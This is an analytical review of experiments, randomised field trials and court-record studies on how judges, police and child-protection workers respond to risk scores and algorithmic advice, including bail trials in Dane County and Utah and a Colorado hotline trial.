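Dietvorst and colleagues found that people allowed to move a model's forecast by only 2 percentiles were about as willing to use the model as people allowed to move it by 10. On average, people changed forecasts by less than they were allowed. In an experiment with 818 people, the researchers also found that those who had been free to adjust forecasts kept their confidence in the model after it erred.

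The airline figures suggest that people can lose interest in a model without seeing it fail. When Logg and colleagues gave no error rate, 66 percent of participants chose the model over their own estimate. When Dietvorst and colleagues stated the model's average error, 4.3 ranks, 47 percent did. This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments also differed in their pay rules and the number of forecasts. But it is relevant to agencies that publish validation studies, since stating a tool's error may discourage some people from using it at the outset.

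Most decision aids resemble a different condition in these experiments, in which participants saw every forecast from the model and could use it as much or as little as they liked. In the laboratory, their forecasts differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, against 18.7 for people who never saw the model's forecasts and had to choose between those and their own. The participants who saw the forecasts also made smaller errors. All-or-nothing choices therefore probably exaggerate how much advice officials would ignore when it is simply shown on screen.

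In the airline task, people who could change ten of the model's forecasts by any amount chose to use the model far more often than people who could not change any, but they were no more accurate overall. When they changed a forecast, they tended to change it by a lot. Capping the size of each change worked better, but a legal decision such as whether to detain someone doesn't allow a similar cap, because the judge must either detain or release the person.

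### National security professionals

Most of these participants were students or online workers, but Logg and colleagues repeated their advice experiment with 70 US national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors, and compared them with 301 people recruited online. Both groups guessed a man's weight and then estimated the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or EU government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017. The advice on each event was a probability from a public forecasting tournament.

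Lay people again gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice with either label, so their reluctance was not specific to machines. The difference between the two groups was 0.6 standard deviations, about twice the difference between the two labels. Logg and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which practising attorneys likewise took less advice than law students.

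Logg and colleagues also report that ignoring the algorithm made the professionals less accurate than the lay group. That finding is much weaker because it rests on three events. The algorithm's advice was 20 percent for Tesla, 12 percent for the sanctions and 54 percent for Britain's departure notice. Tesla fell short, and the other two events happened. On a scale from 0 (best) to 1, the advice had Brier scores of 0.04, 0.77 and 0.21, which average 0.34. Someone who answered 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25. People who discounted the advice on the sanctions question were right to do so, though they could not have known that when they made their forecasts.

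The experiment is still one of the more direct tests of how security officials respond to numerical probabilities, and the officials in it barely changed their judgments. That fits with analysts leaving the classified market's numbers out of their reports. But everyone in the experiment received advice as a number, so we can't know from it whether the professionals would have listened more to "unlikely" than to "12 percent". The sample was also small, and nearly all the participants were men who had volunteered through professional email lists.

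### Advice that agrees with the official

*‘Just like I thought’*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. The researchers infer that officers with discretion may catch a faulty recommendation, but that a fair system will do little to correct an officer's bias if the officer follows it only when it matches what they already think.

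An officer who follows advice they already agreed with is not relying on it, and trusting such advice more is not necessarily a bias. Suppose an officer and a system each pick the right one of two options 70 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they agree, they are right about 84 percent of the time. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the officer gains no accuracy by switching to the system's answer. If the system is instead right 80 percent of the time, it is right in about 63 percent of disagreements. Whether these officers were making a mistake therefore depends on how accurate they and the system were.

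Selective adherence means following advice only when it fits one's expectations, including stereotypes. Two experiments tested for this and for automation bias, using predictions about teachers' performance. Participants saw a prediction, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that other evidence contradicted. They did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. But when the second experiment varied the teachers' ethnic background, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

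If officials behave in this way, checking the tool for bias will not be enough. In an invented example, a tool recommends action against 20 percent of people in each of two groups and is equally accurate for both. Officials follow the recommendation half the time for one group and 70 percent of the time for the other. They then act against 10 percent of the first group and 14 percent of the second, although an audit of the recommendations would find no difference. The experiments on teachers show this pattern for only one kind of judgement and one stereotype, and it may not carry over to bail or child protection.

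### Risk scores in the laboratory

Other researchers gave lay people descriptions of real or realistic defendants and asked them to predict who would offend again, with or without a risk score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise two of these studies. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) found that participants changed their predictions in 7 percent of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. Green and Chen (2019) found that people with the advice predicted better than people without it, but still clearly worse than the algorithm alone. False alarms fell for both Black and white defendants, but the advice affected high-risk defendants differently depending on their race.

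How small seven percent is depends on how often people and the algorithm initially disagreed. If every change was towards the advice, an initial disagreement rate of 30 percent would mean that people gave way in nearly a quarter of the disagreements. A rate of 10 percent would mean that they gave way in most of them.

How well unaided people compare with algorithms also depends on feedback. In a study by Dressel and Farid (2018), lay people predicted reoffending relatively well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi attribute this partly to the fact that participants learned after each prediction whether they had been right. People were considerably less accurate in studies that withheld this information, as the theory of kind and wicked environments predicts. Laboratory feedback can therefore make human judges look better than they are, since judges in court get much slower and less complete feedback.

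### Stakes and repetition

The rewards in these studies were small. Participants in the admissions experiments could earn up to $10 for good forecasts, and the national security professionals competed for an iPad. None of them had to answer to the press, a supervisor or a defendant. A real official might follow the tool more than these participants did, for fear of being blamed for ignoring a warning, or less, if they expected to answer personally for the result. Because participants were paid for accuracy, they also didn't have to decide how much risk is too much, as an official does.

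The experiments were also short. In the 2015 studies, people saw at most 15 practice forecasts before choosing, while a call screener may see thousands of scores. Confidence that falls after 15 forecasts might keep falling, or it might recover once an official has seen enough errors by both the tool and people to compare them. A 20-minute session is too short to show which would happen. The early experiments also tested models that produced only a number, so we can learn little from them about advice from a language model, which can give reasons and answer objections.

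Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, use mathematical models to examine how a judge's willingness to follow advice might change from case to case. In these models, a judge who disagrees with the tool is more likely to follow it after seeing its advice in a larger share of past cases. The judge is less likely to follow it as it flags more people as high risk, because a judge can act on only so many warnings. Seeing more of the tool's errors also makes the judge less likely to follow it, which resembles what Dietvorst and colleagues observed. The models draw on psychology and economics, and Raji and Liu do not claim to have measured these responses in judges.

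Even so, the argument shows how a well-run experiment could mislead an agency. A judge who wants to treat all cases alike might follow the tool only if it has given advice in more than 60 percent of cases so far. If researchers showed the advice in a random half of cases, this judge would soon ignore it, and the researchers would find almost no effect. If the court then provided the advice in every case, the same judge would follow it every time.

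## Field trials in courts and child protection

Researchers have worked with a few courts and child-protection agencies to test how a tool's advice affects officials' decisions about people's liberty or children's safety. Officials see the advice in a random selection of real cases but not in the rest. The two sets of cases are alike on average, so a difference in decisions that is too large to be due to chance must come from the advice.

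These trials also measure reliance directly, as the rate at which officials agree with the tool when they see its advice minus the rate when they do not. Researchers can calculate both rates because the tool can produce a recommendation for every case, including those where the official does not see it.

### One judge in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues gave a judge the PSA at a random selection of bail hearings. Defendants did not know whether the judge had it, so they could not react to the recommendation itself, and any effect of the advice had to come through the judge's decision. The interim data cover 1,891 cases. The table counts each combination of the judge's decision and the PSA's recommendation, and gives each count as a percentage of all cases in that half of the trial.

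| Judge's decision | PSA recommended signature bond | PSA recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Without the PSA: signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 195 (20.7%) |
| Without the PSA: cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 149 (15.8%) |
| With the PSA: signature bond | 543 (57.3%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| With the PSA: cash bail | 70 (7.4%) | 173 (18.2%) |

Adding the cells in which the judge and the PSA agreed gives an agreement rate of 69.9 percent without the PSA and 75.5 percent with it. The advice raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0, 95 percent confidence interval roughly 1.7 to 9.5). If the advice never led the judge to depart from the recommendation, it prevented about a fifth of the disagreements that would otherwise have occurred.

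Seeing the PSA's recommendation made the judge more likely to impose cash bail in some cases and less likely in others. When the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43 percent of cases without seeing the recommendation and 52 percent after seeing it. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 15 percent of cases without seeing the recommendation and 11 percent after seeing it. These changes cancelled out, so the judge imposed cash bail on about 25 percent of defendants either way, and the PSA's effect was not visible in the overall bail rate.

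The judge's decisions were no more accurate with the PSA than without it, but the judge relied on it so little that a large gain was unlikely. If the advice changed 5.6 percent of decisions and 60 percent of the changed decisions were right, the error rate would fall by only 1.1 percentage points, too little for a trial of this size to detect reliably.

### Comparing the judge with the tool alone

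Random assignment solves the selective labels problem when researchers compare the judge with and without the advice, but not when they compare the judge with the PSA alone, because no case in the trial was decided by the PSA alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate the largest and smallest differences in error rates that are consistent with the data. A simplified version, using only the cases without the PSA, illustrates the method.

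1. When the judge and the PSA agree, they are right or wrong together, so these cases can't make one better than the other.
2. In 195 cases the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge granted a signature bond. The court saw what these people did, so we can count who was right.
3. In 89 cases the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge imposed cash bail. Nobody knows what these people would have done on a signature bond, so the PSA could be right about all of them, none, or any number in between.

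If 39 of the 195 people missed court, the judge would have been wrong about those 39 and the PSA about the other 156, which is 117 more errors. Even if the PSA was right about all 89 unknown cases, it would have made 28 more errors than the judge overall. The PSA must do worse than the judge whenever fewer than about 27 percent of the 195 missed court.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone made significantly more errors than the judge, whether or not the judge saw its advice, when the outcome was a missed court date or a new violent crime. A large language model tested in the same 2024 paper also did worse than the judge, but language models have improved so much since then that this result is now mainly of historical interest.

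The misclassification rate treats a needless cash bail and a missed hearing as equally bad, and the comparison depends heavily on this. In the invented example, the PSA's 156 errors are all needless cash bail and the judge's 39 are all missed hearings. A county that considered a missed hearing more than four times as bad as a needless cash bail would prefer the PSA's recommendations in those 195 cases. The researchers' method allows unequal weights, but a court would still have to choose them.

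The trial's other weakness is that it evaluated a single judge. The standard error of 2.0 accounts for chance in which cases were assigned the PSA, but not for differences between judges. Another judge might have followed the PSA much more or ignored it. This judge may also have been unusually good at predicting, since a study of another city found that most judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than the algorithm.

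### Utah, where judges were harsher than the tool

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports the second court trial, from the same series of experiments, which randomised the PSA in four Utah counties. The researchers assigned groups by defendant rather than by case, so a person arrested several times stayed in the same group. The analysis uses 9,855 cases and counts only each defendant's first arrest during the trial.

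Utah judges make the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing or any statement from the defendant or either side's lawyer. A judge sees the charges, an officer's sworn account of the arrest, the results of the judge's own online search of criminal history and, in half of the trial, the PSA. "Release" here means release without cash bail, and the percentages below are again shares of all cases in that half of the trial. The two entries marked "about" are calculated by subtracting the other three from 100.

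| Judge's decision | PSA recommended release | PSA recommended against release |
|---|---|---|
| Without the PSA: release | 13.3% | 5.0% |
| Without the PSA: cash bail | 52.7% | about 29.0% |
| With the PSA: release | 18.0% | 5.6% |
| With the PSA: cash bail | 46.1% | about 30.3% |

Utah's judges agreed with the PSA in 42.3 percent of cases when they were not shown it and in 48.3 percent when they were, an increase of 6.0 points. The standard error is about 1.0 if the cases are independent. The increase is close to Dane County's, but Utah's judges disagreed with the PSA far more often to begin with, so the advice removed only about a tenth of the disagreements.

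The PSA's recommendations were about equally strict in Dane County and Utah, but the Dane County judge was more lenient than the recommendations, while the Utah judges were harsher.

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended against release without bail | 36% | 35% |
| Judge imposed cash bail, without the PSA | 25% | 82% |
| Judge imposed cash bail, with the PSA | 26% | 76% |
| Agreement without the PSA | 69.9% | 42.3% |
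| Agreement with the PSA | 75.5% | 48.3% |

Utah's judges may have imposed cash bail so often because they had heard no argument for release and knew that a later hearing could change the decision, though the trial did not test this. Their decisions were weakly related to the PSA's recommendations. When they did not see the PSA, they agreed with it only slightly more often than the roughly 40 percent expected if they had imposed bail at the same rate but without regard to anything it measures.

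Seeing the PSA made Utah's judges more lenient. When it recommended release, judges imposed cash bail in about 72 percent of cases if they saw the recommendation and about 80 percent if they didn't. When it recommended against release, they imposed bail about 85 percent of the time whether or not they saw the recommendation. Overall, seeing the PSA raised the share of defendants released without bail from 18.3 to 23.6 percent.

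The published figures also allow a rough check on whether this led to more crime. Imai and colleagues report the share of people in each cell of the first Utah table who were arrested or cited for a new jailable offence within two years of entering the trial. Weighting those rates by cell size gives 16.3 percent without the PSA and 17.1 percent with it. The difference of 0.8 percentage points has a standard error of about 0.75. The trial therefore found no clear increase, but it can't rule out a rise of about 2 points.

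In Utah, Imai and colleagues handled selective labels differently. The judges worked from files, so the researchers could obtain the same documents and adjust for everything in them, using a language model to turn the officers' written accounts into data. They assumed that nothing outside the files influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behaviour. This assumption is much more plausible here than at a live hearing, where a judge can react to the defendant's manner, but it would fail if a judge remembered a defendant from an earlier case.

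Imai and colleagues also question whether a risk score is the right kind of advice. Suppose two defendants each have a 40 percent chance of a new arrest if released. Cash bail would cut the first one's chance to 10 percent and leave the second one's at 40. A risk score treats them the same, although bail would help only with the first. Imai and colleagues propose scoring decisions by what would happen under each option. They distinguish people whose arrest bail would prevent from those it would not affect and those it would make more likely to offend. They have not built such a tool, but the distinction helps explain the results of a trial in child protection.

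### Child-protection teams in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial that ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. It covered 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals to the county's hotline. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discussed the latest referrals and decided which families to investigate. They investigated about 30 percent, compared with a national average of about 50 percent.

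The tool was closely related to the one in Allegheny County. It scored each child from 1 to 20 on the chance that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. That chance was below 0.5 percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at 15 and 48 percent at 20. The model's AUC was 0.76, where 0.5 is no better than chance. It relied mainly on the family's history with the agency and did not use the new allegation, so the workers always had important information that the model lacked.

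The researchers randomised by household, and a child reported to the hotline again stayed in the same group. After the team heard the allegation, one member looked up the score, which was blank for the control group. Teams did not have to consult the tool or act on it, but they recorded the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available. Actual use may be higher, because some teams probably looked at the score without recording it.

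Child-protection records are a poor test of such a tool because they depend on the agency's own decisions. Grimon and Mills instead used hospital records from across the state. They built an index of harm from six kinds of visit that studies have linked to maltreatment, such as visits for injuries or drug exposure. They counted visits starting 30 days after a child entered the trial, to exclude medical care prompted by an investigation.

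| Outcome per child | Without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.050 | 0.046 |
| Urgent or emergency admissions | 0.543 | −0.069 (−13%) | 0.112 |
| Admissions for injury | 0.166 | −0.034 (−21%) | 0.068 |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −0.034 (−44%) | 0.063 |
| Visits with a confirmed maltreatment code | 0.012 | −0.002 (−16%) | 0.585 |
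| Chance of being in the worst 1 percent on the index | 1.5% | −0.9 points (−60%) | 0.004 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect. The headline result, a 21 percent fall in admissions for injury, is uncertain because its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. The effect on the harm index only just passes the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers had not specified in advance how they would combine the six outcomes. Other ways of combining them gave p-values from 0.045 to 0.10. The researchers had not planned the test for the worst 1 percent either.

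More reassuringly, all six outcomes moved in the same direction. The total number of hospital visits hardly changed, so families were probably not just avoiding hospitals. In 11 percent of the cases assigned to the tool, the teams tried to look up the score but could not get it. Those children fared about the same as the control group, as we would expect if the score itself caused the improvement.

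### How a score can help people who do not follow it

The tool did not change the share of families that the teams investigated. At every score, including the high ones, a child's chance of being investigated was about the same whether or not the teams could see the scores. A measure of reliance based on agreement, as in the bail trials, would have been close to zero.

Grimon and Mills argue that the score helped teams make better choices about which families to investigate, using information the score did not capture. Because the trial was randomised, children in the two groups faced the same danger on average before any decision. Among children whom teams did not investigate, the later harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the tool than without it. This suggests that teams with the tool were leaving out children who were already safer, though the p-value was only a little under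 0.1. Investigators, who normally did not know the score, also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had the tool, compared with 6 percent when it did not.

The workers' notes offer some clues about how this happened. Teams with the tool were more likely to mention siblings or custody (up 4.1 percentage points from 59 percent) and to use words about time, such as "prior" and "new" (up 4.3 points from 65 percent). Nearly all of the reduction in harm came in complicated cases, such as those where workers noted uncertainty. The researchers believe the score helped by summarising a long family history, which left the team more time to consider whether the new allegation meant that something had changed.

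They formalise this with a simple model. Let $r$ be a child's true risk, with average $\alpha$ across all children, and let $m = r + \varepsilon$ be the team's impression of it, where $\varepsilon$ is random error. The team's best estimate of the risk is

$$E[r \mid m] = (1-\gamma)\,\alpha + \gamma\, m, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

so a team with a noisy impression should stay close to the average, and a team with a clear one should trust what it has seen. If the variances of the risk and the error are both 1, the average squared mistake is 0.5. If the tool helps the team to halve the variance of its error, the average squared mistake falls to 0.33, even though nobody has followed a recommendation. The model assumes that the tool reduces noise, however, so it shows only that the explanation is coherent.

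Visits also do not always help high-scoring children the most. Among children with the highest scores, 30 percent had already had an investigation in the previous year, and another might have achieved little. The teams may have been judging which children a visit would help, while the model predicted only which children were likely to enter care. State law also requires an investigation for some allegations whatever the score, and forbids one where the allegation would not amount to abuse or neglect.

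The results do not show that the number itself mattered. Seeing any score may have reminded the team to consider the family's history, in which case a simple prompt or checklist might have worked as well.

### Workers with the tool against the tool alone

Grimon and Mills also estimate what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores and ignored the workers' views. The law did not allow them to test this, so they used the control group and made assumptions about the outcomes they could not see.

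1. Where the workers and the score would have made the same choice, the child's actual outcome stands.
2. Where the workers investigated and the score would not have, they assume that the child would have been no worse off without the visit. This favours the tool.
3. Where the workers did not investigate and the score would have, they subtract a hypothetical benefit from the child's harm index, and repeat the calculation for a range of benefits.

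Workers with the tool did better than this favourable version of the tool alone, though the difference was within the range of chance. If an investigation reduces harm by more than about one standard deviation, the two did about equally well. An effect that large seems unlikely, since children who went into foster care differed from other children by only about half a standard deviation. The claim in the paper's abstract that the combination "would outperform algorithmic automation" is stronger than this estimate supports.

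A second exercise concerns a rule that would require an investigation at the highest scores. In the control group, children who scored 20 and were not investigated later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average. When teams had the tool, the index for such children was about 0.1 standard deviations above the average. This drop is also uncertain (p = 0.07), but if it is real, teams with the tool were already finding most of the children the rule would be meant to catch.

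### Small groups and corrected drafts

The claims about race are weaker than the claims about harm. The sample included only 170 Black children. Among children with below-median scores, the researchers' regression implies that teams without the tool investigated about 69 percent of Black children and 27 percent of others. With the tool, the figures were about 32 and 30 percent. The paper's text gives the gap without the tool as 60 percentage points, but the regression gives 43.

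Some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, and siblings usually get the same decision, so a handful of families could account for much of the change. In the preregistered analysis, which uses the full 1 to 20 score, the reduction was not statistically significant. The result would be important if it were replicated in a county with more Black families, but this trial can't establish it.

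The February 2026 version corrects two results from earlier drafts, which were titled *The Impact of Algorithmic Tools on Child Protection*. One draft reported that the tool had a highly significant effect on differences in harm between groups of children, but the significance came from an error in how the statistical software ran the test. The estimated reductions are still more than half for each group, but they are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Another draft found that investigations became slightly less closely tied to the score when teams had the tool. This result disappeared once Grimon and Mills removed 544 children whose cases had gone to an overflow team that never used the tool.

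The trial's randomisation was also flawed. The partner organisation accidentally overwrote the group assignments of 238 children, whom the researchers excluded, and another 80 children moved from the control group to the group with the tool. Assuming that none of the 80 came to harm, which is the assumption least favourable to the tool, the effect on the harm index falls from 0.050 to 0.041 standard deviations and its p-value rises to 0.10.

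### Team decisions and voluntary use

The trials differ in ways that could explain why advice seems to have helped in Colorado and not in Dane County. A judge decides alone, while the Colorado teams had to talk until they agreed, so one member's doubts about a score could reach everyone. Grimon and Mills found larger benefits in bigger teams, particularly for disadvantaged children, but most of these differences were too uncertain to count as evidence, and the county did not assign team sizes at random. The PSA also mostly turns facts the judge already has into a recommendation, whereas the Colorado tool summarised records that would take a team a long time to read and made no recommendation.

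The outcomes are not comparable either, because the Dane County researchers measured whether the judge classified defendants correctly, while the Colorado researchers measured harm to children. A tool could fail the first kind of test and pass the second by helping officials make better use of investigations or bail conditions without improving their predictions.

The Colorado result is harder to apply elsewhere because teams used the score voluntarily. Managers encouraged them to consult it, and workers were trained on what it left out. If all of the benefit came from cases in which teams recorded a score, the effect in those cases was about 0.07 standard deviations, rather than the overall 0.05. An agency where staff looked up the score less often would see less benefit. Making the score binding would remove the workers' own judgement, which the researchers think was the source of the gains.

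Another randomised trial in child protection, by Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022), found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. It was too small, and too disrupted by the pandemic, to measure effects on children. The researchers randomised by team and day, so a family that came back to the hotline could switch groups.

The Colorado county made the tool available for every referral when the trial ended in March 2022. The researchers' hospital records run to June 2022, so the county adopted the tool before anyone could have known whether it had reduced harm.

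## Court records of judges' overrides

A randomised trial usually follows a few officials for a year or two. Court records cover every judge in a state or city, often for many years, so they can show whether judges keep using a score once it is no longer new. But these courts gave the score to all their judges at once, leaving no comparable cases without it. Researchers have had to find other comparisons in the records, such as those created by a rule that changed on a known date or a rota that sends similar defendants to different judges.

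### Kentucky after 2011

In June 2011, Kentucky began requiring bail judges to consider a risk assessment. Law professor Megan Stevenson studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). As The Intercept (2020) reports, the share of people who went home without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, and by more among people the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the start of 2016, more than half of this increase had disappeared. Stevenson attributes this to judges "going back to their prior ways."

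A study of only the first few months would have found a large effect and missed the decline. This is a reason for caution about the child-protection trial in Colorado, which lasted 16 months.

Kentucky changed more than one thing in 2011, so the 13 points don't show which part of the policy mattered. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates the parts. Kentucky judges could already see whether the tool rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. The new policy kept the same formula but added a recommendation against money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. High-risk defendants got no such recommendation, so they can serve as a comparison group.

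Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, first compared the change in judges' decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk ones. Decisions not to set money bail became about 50 percent more common, as if they had risen from 30 per 100 cases to 45. She then looked only at defendants just above and just below the line between moderate and high risk, whose scores were very similar. Other things besides the recommendation also changed at that line, but those differences had existed before the policy. She therefore measured how much the gap in judges' decisions at the line changed after June 2011, and found an increase of around 40 percent.

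These figures could still be too high, because some judges may have ignored the risk level before 2011 and begun to look at it only when the policy told them to. To estimate how common this was, Albright used the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Judges' decisions at that line before the policy suggest that they were already using the risk level in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the other 20 percent, she estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the cut-off. A rough calculation gives a similar range. If the whole effect in those 20 percent of cases came from seeing the risk level, the recommendation would still account for four-fifths of the 40 percent, or 32 percent.

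She also looked at cases where people charged with misdemeanours had no risk factors. A judge can easily see without a tool that these defendants are low risk, yet lenient decisions in their cases rose by about 15 percentage points.

### Recommendations as cover against blame

If judges used the tool only to learn how risky a defendant was, adding a recommendation to an unchanged prediction should have made no difference. Albright attributes the difference to the recommendation reducing the judge's liability. When a judge releases someone on the tool's recommendation and the person commits a crime, some of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation.

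In a simplified version of her model, a judge weighs two costs. Let $p$ be the chance that the defendant will miss court or face a new arrest, $C$ the cost to the judge if that happens, and $K$ the cost the judge attaches to holding someone on money bail. The judge decides against money bail when

$$p \times C < K, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \frac{K}{C}$$

If $C$ is five times $K$, the judge is lenient with anyone whose risk is below 20 percent. If a recommendation takes away a third of the blame, $C$ falls to 3.33 times $K$ and the threshold rises to 30 percent. Defendants with a risk between 20 and 30 percent now avoid money bail, although the judge's estimate of their risk has not changed.

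Blame is a good explanation of why the recommendation could matter, but the Kentucky data don't test it directly. Judges may instead have read the recommendation as an instruction from the state, or as a sign of what their colleagues would do. Comparing judges who face an election soon with those who don't would be a better test, because their exposure to blame differs.

Albright cites two other studies that support the broader claim that recommendations change decisions. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) found that judges gave different sentences when someone had miscalculated the range recommended by sentencing guidelines. Hausman (2024) found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its tool. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so the fall can't be attributed to the removal alone.

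Albright's data end in 2013, before most of the period over which Stevenson measured the decline. So they can't show whether judges came to feel less protected by the recommendation or drifted back to old habits for some other reason.

### Virginia's sentencing scores

In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared Kentucky with Virginia, where judges see a risk score when sentencing people for felonies. Officials had said the score was meant to lower the prison population, according to Stevenson's abstract for Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021). Judges responded to the score by giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but total incarceration did not fall.

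The final version of Stevenson and Doleac's study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), found no detectable gain in public safety either. Judges systematically departed from the recommendations, which suggests they had aims other than preventing crime. *Judging Risk*, by Garrett and Monahan, likewise found that Virginia judges' use of the score varied widely.

Some judges gave harsher sentences to young or Black defendants after the score was introduced, and more lenient ones to people convicted of rape. Age is a difficult case for any sentencing score. A tool that predicts reoffending will rate young people as high risk because they reoffend more often, but many judges regard youth as a reason for mercy. Sentencing law allows judges to consider both, so a judge who departs from the score in favour of a young defendant is not necessarily making a mistake.

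In the 2019 version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac report that judges appeared to use the score less over time, as judges in Kentucky did. Neither state's records can show whether this made decisions worse. The decline was an improvement if judges were learning to ignore bad advice, but finding out would require checking whether their departures from the score were right.

### Scoring overrides in one city

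In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) study judges' overrides of a bail tool in a large mid-Atlantic city. The 2023 working paper gives the method in detail. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The city built its own tool, which adds up points for factors such as age, past convictions and pending charges and converts them to scores from 1 to 6. The tool recommends detention for the defendants with the top score for a new arrest, about 16 percent of the total, and release, with or without conditions, for everyone else.

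The city had been giving judges scores since the mid-2000s, and judges still paid attention to them. Release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switches from release to detention. The declines in Kentucky and Virginia are therefore not inevitable, though it is unclear from the records why this city differed. Its pretrial agency had updated the tool several times using data on local defendants, which may have helped.

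Judges overrode 12 percent of the release recommendations and 54 percent of the detention recommendations. In every 100 cases, about 10 people stayed in jail against the tool's advice and 9 went home against it. If judges overrode tools mainly to protect themselves, we would expect a much larger share of the overrides to be for detention. Some of the 10 probably stayed in jail because they could not pay the money bail on which the judge was willing to release them.

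Jon Kleinberg and colleagues had earlier found, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), that a machine-learning algorithm could substantially outperform bail judges working alone. The judges in this city saw a tool's advice, so Angelova and colleagues could ask whether a judge with an algorithm does better than the algorithm alone.

A fair comparison gives the judge and the algorithm the same release rate. If a judge releases 83 percent of defendants, the algorithm would release the 83 percent with the lowest scores. The judge detained some of those people, so we can't observe whether they would have missed court or faced a new arrest, which the researchers call misconduct. The court's rota helps researchers get around this problem, known as selective labels. About 60 judges take turns in a court that sits day and night, so chance largely decides which judge a defendant gets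 within the same shift and period.

1. Take only the defendants at or below some risk score. Thanks to the rota, every judge saw a similar group of them.
2. For each judge, calculate the share of this group that the judge released, and the misconduct rate among those people.
3. Plot the judges as points, draw a line through them and extend it to a release rate of 100 percent. The line's height there estimates the misconduct rate of the whole group, including the people whom judges detained. If judges who released 80, 90 and 95 percent had misconduct rates of 13, 13.5 and 13.75 percent, the line would reach 14 percent.
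4. Repeat this for other risk scores. The result is the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate from about 70 to 100 percent.
5. Compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, and correct for judges who look good or bad by luck.

By this measure, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6.1). On average, the misconduct rate among people they released was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, higher than the algorithm's would have been. Replacing the city's points tool with a machine-learning model like Kleinberg's lowered the algorithm's misconduct rate by only another 0.4 points, so the simple tool achieved most of the possible gain.

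Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This estimate is less certain, with a standard error of 14.1 percentage points. It depends on another estimate, that 14.7 percent of all defendants would commit misconduct if judges released everyone, compared with 15.9 percent of the people they actually released. Judges detained about 17 percent of defendants, so these figures imply that only about 9 percent of the detained people would have committed misconduct. But the 14.7 percent estimate has a standard error of 1.0 percentage point. If the true figure were two standard errors higher, at 16.7 percent, about 21 percent of the detained people would have committed misconduct, which would mean that judges were detaining riskier people than they released.

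Releasing everyone would also be expected to increase total misconduct. About 13 of every 100 defendants now miss court or face a new arrest, and the estimate for universal release is nearly 15. The rate among released defendants falls only because more people are released.

The headline figure of 90 percent is more robust. In a more cautious version, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made the assumption least favourable to the algorithm about everyone beyond that point. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. These results depend on the rota, though. When the researchers ignored it and assumed only that the detained people's misconduct rate was between 0 and 100 percent, the share of judges doing worse could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

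### The judges who beat the algorithm

The remaining 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm, and their skill seems to be real. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the two halves, after allowing for noise.

Ten percent of the 62 judges is about six people, and the data are too noisy to say exactly which six. To study what made judges good, Angelova and colleagues therefore used a looser definition, counting a judge as high-skill if the estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 percent. A judge with an 80 percent chance of doing worse would qualify. As a group, the high-skill judges still had a misconduct rate 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the others' rate was 3.5 points above it.

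High-skill judges did not override the tool less often than other judges, or for defendants with different scores. They also treated the facts the tool uses in much the same way. Years of experience, party and legal training did not predict skill. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be high-skill, but this estimate is uncertain.

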